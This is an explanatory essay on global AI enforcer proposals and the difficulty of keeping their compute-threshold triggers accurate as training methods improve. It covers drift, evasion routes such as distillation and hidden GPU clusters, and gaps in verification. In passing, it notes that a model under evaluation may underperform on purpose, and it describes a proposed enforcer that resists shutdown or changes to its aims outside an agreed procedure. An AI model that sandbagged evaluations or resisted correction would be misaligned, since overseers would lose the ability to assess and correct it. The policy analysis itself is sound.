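# Keeping a global enforcer's fixed intervention rules up to date as technology changes

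## What a backstop enforcer is and why its rules are fixed in advance

A backstop enforcer is an AI system or institution that is strong enough to stop anyone but acts only when someone crosses a stated line. The idea comes up mostly in writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and about other technologies, such as engineered pathogens, that a small group could use to do irreversible harm to everyone. Ordinary policing tolerates some failures, but if a single failure could end civilisation, somebody has to be able to prevent it everywhere. People who accept this usually want the enforcer to do as little else as possible.

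The enforcer's mandate is the full set of rules on when it must, may and may not act. A trigger is a stated condition that makes it intervene, such as troops crossing a border or a computation above a certain size. Designers usually want to settle the triggers before the enforcer starts work and make them hard to change afterwards. But as technology changes, a trigger that fits today's dangerous methods can miss new ones or keep forbidding something that has become harmless. If someone is given the power to correct triggers, others have a reason to try to steal that power.

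### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule. Lawmakers decide in advance what it forbids, so applying it takes little judgement once the car's speed is known. A law against driving at an unsafe speed is a standard, because a court decides what counts as unsafe when a case comes up.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) based an economic analysis on this difference in timing. He argued that rules take more work to create because somebody has to do the thinking beforehand. Standards take more work to use because each driver has to guess what a court would call unsafe, and the court has to work it out afresh. Rules and standards also affect behaviour differently, because people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to something they are planning.

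*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), a later encyclopedia entry, gives an example closer to dangerous technology. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, which ones count. Kaplow treats the difference as one of degree. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of toxicity, the vague law already works almost like a list. Rules can also be complex, as in tax codes, which are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked what a person ought to pay.

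Most of this analysis concerns penalties that follow an act and deter the next one. Kaplow notes that it needs modifying where a decision governs future conduct, as with licences and injunctions, and a backstop enforcer is much closer to an injunction than to a speeding fine. There may be no court after a catastrophe to decide what a standard meant, so an enforcer working under one would have to decide that itself before the harm occurred. Everyone else might learn its interpretation only when it intervened.

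### Four proposals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early version, the "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its makers would explicitly program its goals, including strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly modifying its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. It would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods, stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

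That is a wide mandate for a backstop. Goertzel leaves humanity free to work out what sort of future it wants, but he does not define any area where the Nanny may not intervene. Hardly anything on the list is a bright-line rule. The machine must judge, for example, whether a strong majority would object to an action they have not heard of, so much of the rules' content remains open even though their wording is fixed.

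Two later proposals borrow a name from political philosophy. Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state" protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing more. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by an AI alignment researcher, applies the idea to geopolitics. A leading power or a coalition would build the system, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would stop invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful ASIs that are not aligned to it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or alter its aims, except through a procedure the major powers agreed on beforehand.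 National governments would still handle one-off murders and other smaller-scale crimes, and countries could form a world government as long as nobody coerced them.

The post then adds duties that are harder to define, including blocking premature claims to outer space and "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. Several commenters thought the proposal failed at this point. One objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense. Another asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. That is a fair question, because it is unclear whether this would count as an "invasion", which looks like the plainest trigger on the list.

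*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation that hosted the 2025 post's author, extends the scheme to space settlement. News of an attack on one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next, so no central government could punish it in time. Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry an ASI nightwatchman, which would keep overwhelming power over any colony the probe founded. No probe could leave that colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code that requires colonists to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe (which some speculative physics suggests may be possible) or create astronomical amounts of suffering. It might also enforce contracts between distant colonies and collect taxes for public goods. The colonists would govern themselves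 in everything else.

Forethought calls this a lock-in event, meaning that it would make some feature of the world, here the code, very likely to persist for a very long time. A code that is too broad and too hard to update could block moral and social progress, but if it is too narrow or too easy to update, rogue actors could exploit loopholes in it or rewrite it.

The fourth proposal has no superintelligent enforcer, because it aims to prevent one from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and oversees a technical body that coordinates inspections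 and may revise some of the treaty's numbers. Member states enforce the treaty and can escalate against a violator from sanctions to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware.

The draft forbids developing ASI by any means and restricts research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. Its most precise limits are on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and must accept monitoring. Below 10^22, they don't need approval. The largest cluster anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the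 upper one. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. People may keep using existing AI models, and research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stays unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. Their draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. This turns the standard into something close to a bright-line rule, because the inspector only has to establish how much computation went into the training.

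### Why designers want fixed triggers

Part of the appeal of fixed rules is Kaplow's point that people can tell in advance whether they are complying. An engineer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it and know whether it will exceed the threshold, but could not say with any confidence whether an official would later find the model "unreasonably dangerous". This matters for an enforcer that hopes never to use force, because deterrence works only on people who can tell what would provoke a response. Similar agreements often leave military measures implicit, but Scher and colleagues write theirs into the text because they think clear incentives deter better.

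Rivals also need fixed rules so that they can check the enforcer against them. The night-watchman post envisages the major powers first signing a document that sets out the system's duties, then getting enough access to its training to satisfy themselves that it learned those duties and contains no hidden backdoor. It is hard for them to sign such a document if the duties are to be worked out later. The problem is more familiar when the enforcers are states. Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they head off disputes over qualitative language, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

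A cap has to be on something measurable, though. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. They settle for limiting training compute as a proxy for the danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, makes the same choice, on the grounds that compute is objective and allows early intervention.

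Another reason to fix the rules is that an enforcer able to stop everyone could also rule everyone. One commenter on the night-watchman post called a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Another warned that a power to search anywhere for bioweapons would soon tempt its holders to search for other things. A narrow list of triggers gives the enforcer less room for such abuse and gives outsiders a way to notice it. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Scher and colleagues rule out Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, and require the acting state to publish the conditions under which it will stop.

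A commenter on the night-watchman post suggested that an impartial judge whom nobody could sway would allow "more fuzzy rules". That seems right if everyone could trust the machine's judgement, because it could then apply a standard such as "prevent catastrophe" to new technology without anyone rewriting the standard. The same commenter doubted that such trust would come easily, since powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges even when they could have found some. The powers would also have to trust the system before it had any record to justify that trust.

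### A limit meets a new method

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP based on the AI of 2025. It was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art that August, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below the threshold to be dangerous, given the algorithms of the time. The choice rests on the assumption that more capable models require larger training runs.

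Developers have since found more and more ways to improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. Running a finished model is called inference, and the draft treaty's training limit does not count it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives illustrative, not measured, figures. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts, reasons at greater length or works in a larger ensemble. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a run of exactly that size would be lawful once inspectors had approved it, even though the limit was set on the assumption that such a capability would need a hundred times as much training compute. Meanwhile, a harmless model that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training would still require a special exemption.

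A trigger becomes obsolete as the gap grows between what it catches and the danger it was written to catch. Laws already in force have this problem. *Beyond Training* compares existing compute thresholds, including those in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that every one attaches duties to training but not to inference. Scher and colleagues were aware of the problem in 2025. They cited OpenAI's o-series, an early family of models that gained from longer inference, as a sign that their approach might come to rely too heavily on training, and warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

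Familiar methods also come to need less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than fourteen months at the fastest.

The rule then has to change somehow, and there are five main ways for that to happen:

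- A self-adjusting limit contains a formula, so that the number moves without a vote.
- Delegated updating lets a named body change specified details without reopening the rule itself.
- A sunset clause ends the rule or the whole mandate on a set date or condition unless someone renews it.
- Amendment changes the rule or mandate itself, by the procedure that the founding text lays down.
- Reinterpretation keeps the words and changes what the enforcer takes them to mean.

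## How a fixed trigger stops matching the danger it was written for

The choice among these five methods depends on how the trigger has gone wrong. Kaplow's list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply can illustrate three failures: drift, bypass and overreach. Suppose the list lets each factory release a few grams a day of a certain poison. Drift occurs when the measured quantity stays the same but each unit becomes more dangerous. For example, if factories switch to a form of the poison that is ten times as toxic, each can do ten times the harm within its limit. A bypass occurs if somebody invents a poison that is not on the list, because factories can then release as much of it as they like. Overreach occurs if water companies learn to filter out the original poison, because the list then restricts something that no longer hurts anyone.

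Lowering the threshold corrects drift, and raising it or adding an exemption corrects overreach. Changing the threshold doesn't correct a bypass, because inspectors would still be measuring the wrong thing.

Training compute can fail in all three ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute limits as a regulatory tool but calls compute a very crude proxy for risk, because only a chain of correlations links the two. More training compute tends to give a model a lower loss, which means it predicts unseen text better. A lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with more risk. But better training methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute, techniques used after the main training run can add capabilities that the loss doesn't reflect, and better defences can make the same capabilities less dangerous.

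### How fast a compute limit drifts

Let g be the factor by which training methods improve each year. If g is 3, a developer needs only a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. If negotiators fix a limit today, then a training run of T operations in t years' time will be worth

T × g^t

operations at today's efficiency.

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit set just below the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. It uses an older estimate that g, the factor by which a fixed amount of training compute becomes more effective each year, is about 3. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent after one year to a run of 3 × 10^24, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3's. After about 4.2 years it is equivalent to a run of 10^26, since 3^4.2 is about 100. If g is 10, the legal run matches DeepSeek-V3's in under six months and is equivalent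 to 10^26 in two years.

The draft's lower threshold also becomes more permissive as methods improve, which may matter more. Nobody needs approval for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Once methods have improved a hundredfold, a run of that size can do what took 10^24 at the start, so developers could match the capabilities available at the treaty's original ceiling without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues warn that models at the upper threshold will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty takes effect, and they allow the parties to change both thresholds later.

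So a lot depends on g, and nobody knows it well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects the main estimates in its February 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They come from studies that include two by Ho and colleagues, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher, who is first author on the MIRI draft. The last column below applies the formula to each estimate.

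| Estimate | Stage of training | g per year (range) | Years until a 10^24 run is worth 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training only | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 4.2 (1.1 to 11.4) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3 (2 to 40) | 4.2 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 (2 to 50) | 2.6 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |
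| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |

Pre-training is the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. All the ranges are very wide, though they are not strictly comparable because those for Scher and Epoch AI's author are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. Scher's central figure is nearly seven times the one in the treaty he helped to write. If his figure is right, the treaty's hundredfold margin would last about eighteen months.

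Epoch AI explains why the estimates are poor. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. There are usually only a handful of such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which taken literally implies an improvement by a factor of 5^12 a year, or more than two hundred million. The other method is to fit a statistical model to data from many developers. One such model wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks (standard tests), so some of the measured progress may not carry over to real tasks. The Epoch AI post gives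 a best guess of 10 but acknowledges that this figure could easily change.

Other sources give lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, quotes three estimates that put g between about 3 and 4. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained their own small models instead of comparing published ones. They combined public training recipes and bodies of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute required by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a g of only 1.9.

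Their largest runs, though, used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the treaty's limit. That may explain much of the gap, because some innovations help large runs far more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25.

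If this is right, there is no single g. A limit of 10^24 could drift more slowly than a limit of 10^27, because runs under the lower limit would miss the gains that appear only at scale. That would be an argument for strict limits, but researchers have not run the experiment anywhere near 10^24.

### What the newest data add

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pre-training loss of 13 company models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. It proposes that developers use log-perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until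 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Putting a seven into the formula would be a mistake, because the loss falls both when developers find better methods and when they use more compute, and only better methods cause drift. If OpenAI lowered the loss with larger runs, a compute limit would have caught those runs. Estimating g from these data would require knowing how much compute each model took.

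Sources disagree about the cause of the recent acceleration in AI research. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks the default explanation should be a duller one, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. If so, the steep curve mostly shows a company catching up, and it should flatten. gw does not claim to be certain of this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

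So the METR analysis does not by itself change the dates in the table, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that g stays constant. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If g is 3 for one year and then rises to 20, a hundredfold drift takes about 2.2 years instead of 4.2. A treaty that scheduled its first revision for year four, based on the older estimate, would have been out of date for nearly half that time. Given the table, four years looks like the optimistic end of the plausible range and a bad basis for planning.

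### Ways around the limit

Despite drift, compute remains a rough guide to danger. Post-training is a harder problem because it can change a model's capabilities with little effect on the compute that regulators measure.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggested leaving a safety margin for it. But they thought post-training was unlikely to let models skip several generations of scaling.

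That advice is now outdated. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Don't Worry About the Vase also argues that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models (GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception). Pre-training has improved a great deal since then, so compute limits on that stage still have some use. But a regulator who watched only pre-training would have seen almost no change during three years of rapid progress.

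How well a rule covers compute used after pre-training depends on how it is drafted. The European Union's AI Act suggests adding up the compute from all stages before release. The MIRI draft puts a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Both would catch a large reinforcement learning run that a rule on pre-training would miss, although the post-training cap, like any fixed number, will become outdated.

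A limit also gives people a reason to look for a way around it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's argument, a cap on pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Heim and Koessler distinguished efficiency gains, which they treated as natural progress, from deliberate circumvention. That distinction is hard to maintain under a strict limit, because every company that wants a stronger model then has to build it without exceeding the limit.

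Distillation is another route. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model abilities that would have taken much more compute to learn from scratch. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. People who add up training compute usually count only the small model's run. The MIRI draft lets people go on using existing models, so a developer could perhaps use one of them as a teacher and stay well below the treaty's limit. Distillation copies existing abilities with little compute, but it does not by itself take a student beyond what its teachers can do. That makes it a smaller worry than a new training method for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence. It is a larger worry for a trigger meant to keep, say, help with engineered pathogens out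 of wide circulation, if a model that can give such help already exists.

Making a lawful model try a problem many times, instead of training an unlawful one, is getting cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year over three years. In early 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, a hundred attempts cost no more after about 1.8 years than one attempt did at the start. These are prices for using models, so they don't directly measure g. They also reflect competition and possibly subsidies from investors, so the cost of the compute itself may not be falling as fast.

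Finally, developers could abandon deep learning. Heim and Koessler say that compute would become a less useful measure if another paradigm took over, and might stop working as a proxy altogether. They expect any such change to be gradual, which would give a regulator time to react. But this is a forecast, which they made alongside the one about post-training.

### When the limit catches harmless models

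People who write about catastrophe discuss overreach less, but it is the failure that ordinary regulators should expect. Heim and Koessler observe that regulators put duties on large models as a precaution, without proof that the models are dangerous. If the models turn out to be safe, the threshold for those duties should rise as people learn this.

Each year, a fixed compute threshold also covers models further behind the frontier. In July 2024, Epoch AI's data showed that one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put a few others over it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and there may have been a handful more. No model had officially reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 United States executive order. The European threshold therefore separated the largest models of the day from the rest, and the American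 one was above them all, but neither would stay in that position for long. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a run ten times larger than the largest at the time would arrive in about twenty months. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost an estimated $7 million, and the compute that a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years.

In biology, a single compute threshold can miss dangerous models while catching harmless ones. Specialised tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures need about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models. A limit low enough to cover the dangerous tools, if there are any, would also cover many harmless projects in university laboratories. The American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute indicates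 risk in that field at all.

### Should the number go up or down?

There is little agreement about where to set a limit, even when it is first written. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and the means of verifying them. Only four forbid training above a stated amount of compute, and all four date from 2025. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10^25, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27.

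By the drift formula, this thousandfold spread equals 6.3 years of progress at a g of 3, or three years at a g of 10. If 10^27 is the right limit now, 10^24 will be the right limit in three to six years. If 10^24 is already right, the two looser proposals are several years out of date. Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

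Changing the number later is no easier, because the same development can be a reason to raise it or to lower it. Heim and Koessler explain that when training methods improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to hold capability constant. But better methods also let more people, including start-ups and academics, train capable models, so a lower threshold brings many more of them under the rules and makes oversight expensive, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper hardware also brings more developers under the rules, but without making any given run more dangerous, so a regulator who raises the threshold for that reason alone accepts more risk to save money.

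Better defences can also make a fixed trigger outdated. If hospitals can detect and treat an engineered disease quickly, or if AI helps software companies fix security flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, the same model poses less risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper bound on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Depending on how well society adapts, it might fall more slowly, stay where it is, or rise. But AI could also help attackers more than defenders, or more people could want to attack.

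The argument from paperwork mostly does not apply to a backstop enforcer. If a training run could end civilisation, the case for preventing it is stronger now that many small companies can afford one. The argument from better defences still applies, at least to misuse. It is much weaker for superintelligence, since people who fear superintelligence generally doubt that any defence would hold.

An enforcer can lower the chip threshold only as far as it can still find the people who exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work at lower thresholds, but searching for hidden facilities would not. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed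 every one below. A hundred H100s fit in a twelve-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, on the order of a million may have no traceable owner.

A training run of 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit, would take sixteen H100s about two years, the hundred in the container about four months, and a thousand about twelve days. The forbidden run is therefore already within reach of a cluster that satellites would probably miss. If a hundredfold drift forced the treaty to lower its limit to 10^22, the container would need little more than a day. The draft's cap of sixteen chips outside monitored facilities would outlaw such a cluster, but enforcement would then depend more on finding chips than on watching training runs. A lower limit would be set at the right level, but inspectors would depend on informants and sales records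 to enforce it.

### Should a rule that will age be less precise?

If precise limits go out of date this quickly, perhaps designers should write vaguer ones. The legal economists Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi study this choice for ordinary law in *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2007), where they treat precision as a matter of degree. As in Kaplow's analysis, a more specific law takes more work to write but less work each time someone applies it. Fon and Parisi add that a specific law also loses its fit sooner when the world changes, so the faster a lawmaker expects a field to change, the less specific the law should be.

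Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise limit costs 100 units more to draft than a vague ban and saves 25 units a year in disputes. It must stay accurate for four years to recover the extra drafting cost. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency, a limit of 10^24 stays accurate for just over four years at a g of 3, so it is worth writing. At a g of 10 it stays accurate for only two years, and the vague ban is the better choice.

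This works for ordinary law because courts decide what the vague ban means in particular cases, and as their decisions accumulate, people gradually learn what to expect. A backstop enforcer hopes to intervene never or almost never, so there would be few decisions to learn from, and each one might involve an attack on somebody's hardware. Precision in a legal system mostly saves lawyers' fees and judges' time, but under an enforcer it serves deterrence and lets rivals check the enforcer, and those benefits don't shrink when technology moves fast.

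An outdated trigger can also do more harm than an outdated law. A court that applies an outdated pollution law lets some pollution through until the legislature fixes the law, perhaps the next year, but an outdated trigger may let through the one event it existed to prevent. Fon and Parisi's point that expected change increases the drawbacks of precision therefore applies here too. Their remedy of vaguer rules applies much less well, because whoever operates the enforcer would decide what the vague parts mean.

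Heim and Koessler suggest another way to handle a crude measure, which is to pair it with light, reversible requirements and to pair more accurate measures with burdensome, irreversible ones. A compute threshold would then serve as a first filter. A developer who crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine what happened next. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop its precautions, so a threshold that caught harmless models would do little damage.

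Proposals for a backstop enforcer tend to do the reverse, attaching their most drastic consequences to a crude number. An enforcer could adopt part of the idea by treating a large training run as grounds for inspection and using force only against a model that inspectors found dangerous. But Heim and Koessler themselves describe weaknesses in the tests. Inspectors cannot test a model before it exists, which is why Scher and colleagues used compute instead. Inspectors can also rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and the developer or the model may underperform on purpose.

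The MIRI draft combines precise limits on compute with a general ban on developing superintelligence, including by methods that nobody has thought of yet. But if a state found a way to build something dangerous with less than 10^22 FLOP, it would break the ban while staying within every training limit. The other parties would then have no breached compute limit to cite when deciding whether to attack its data centres.

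## Keeping a limit valid without a vote: formulas, relative limits and research bans

Better training methods can make a compute limit out of date, so its drafters can try to allow for them in advance. They can write a formula that lowers the limit every year, tie the limit to something that changes with the technology, or limit measured capability instead of compute. They can also keep the number fixed and slow down the research that would make it out of date. None of these options needs a vote once the rule is in force, which appeals to people worried about who would vote.

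### A limit that falls by formula

The simplest formula divides the limit by the expected rate of progress. If a treaty starts at 10^24 FLOP and its authors expect methods to improve threefold a year, the limit after t years is

10^24 / 3^t

operations. The inputs are a starting value, a date and a rate, and anyone can work out years ahead what the limit will be on a given day. Scher and colleagues did not index MIRI's draft treaty in this way, but they assume the same threefold rate, so their draft is a convenient place to try the idea. The table shows how long the forbidden run would take on sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, and on a single chip, if the chips ran at full speed.

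| Years after the start | Limit (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 14 months |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 1 week | 4 months |

By the last row, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is exempt from inspection can finish a forbidden run in a week, so the treaty would also have to index the cluster cap. To keep a forbidden run at two years on the largest exempt cluster, the cap would have to fall to five chips after one year, one chip after two, and about a sixth of a chip after 4.2 years, which is roughly the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card. The approval threshold would fall from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 28 hours.

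At that scale, inspectors could not do the job by visiting data centres. They would have to license or monitor graphics cards in offices, universities and homes, or make manufacturers build restrictions into the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. This problem comes from better methods, not from the formula. If methods do improve a hundredfold, a small cluster can do what a large one used to, and a fixed limit would not cover it.

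The formula also fails if its assumed rate of progress is wrong, and the error compounds. Suppose the treaty assumes threefold progress a year and the true figure is tenfold, the best guess of Epoch AI's author. After 4.2 years the limit has dropped to 10^22 FLOP, but a run of that size can achieve what would have taken about 160 times the original limit at the start. If progress is only 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's small experiments imply, the limit ends up about seven times stricter than intended.

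Negotiators could replace the assumed rate with a measured one, so that the limit falls each year by the improvement researchers estimated for the previous year. But outsiders can't estimate this well without knowing how much compute each model took to train, and they have been getting that wrong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Overestimating a new model's compute gives too much credit to scale and too little to better methods. A limit based on such estimates would have fallen too slowly, and only the companies it restricted would have had the data to correct it.

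### A ceiling that rises with the enforcer

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* does not use FLOP to set its limit. To stop rival systems, its enforcer would either block the training runs that might produce them or audit the systems closely enough to be sure they would not do anything it wanted to prevent. Because countries will presumably still want powerful AI of their own, the post gives the enforcer a duty to improve itself, or to build stronger and equally well-aligned successors, so that it can raise the level of AI it considers safe for everyone else. The ceiling for the rest of the world therefore depends on the enforcer's own capability.

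This keeps the limit valid as technology improves. If somebody discovers a training method that makes every AI ten times better, the night watchman can adopt it too and keep its lead without anyone changing a numerical limit. Goertzel's AI Nanny could not do this as easily. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against rapidly modifying its own intelligence, so it would have to hold back everyone else's AI instead.

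But the night watchman would need resources to keep its lead. The post leaves open where these would come from, and suggests letting it earn them by taking part ethically in the world economy. An enforcer that was supposed to leave the world alone would then be a business whose income had to keep pace with its potential rivals' income. Suppose, with invented figures, that the night watchman starts with a hundredfold lead and improves threefold a year, while a hidden project improves tenfold a year. The project would catch up in less than four years. A fixed limit would at least stay the same if the enforcer fell behind.

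Self-improvement also weakens the assurance that persuaded the major powers to accept the system. They would have inspected the training of the first version. By the tenth version, they would be relying on the previous nine to have passed on the agreed duties intact, even as each became harder for humans to understand. The powers could insist on inspecting each new version, but that would give them a veto over every rise in the ceiling.

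A ceiling relative to the enforcer also protects only against somebody overpowering the enforcer. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies probably favour attackers so heavily that nobody can build an adequate defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. In a few years, an AI with a tenth of the night watchman's ability might be able to design a pathogen that no AI can design today, and the night watchman might still be unable to stop the outbreak. So the night watchman would also need some absolute limits, and those would go out of date as technology changes.

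Only the night watchman could calculate the ceiling, because it depends on what the system "considers safe". A developer could not know before starting a training run whether it was lawful. Relying on the system's judgment lets the rule adjust itself well, but it also means the rule is no longer a bright-line rule.

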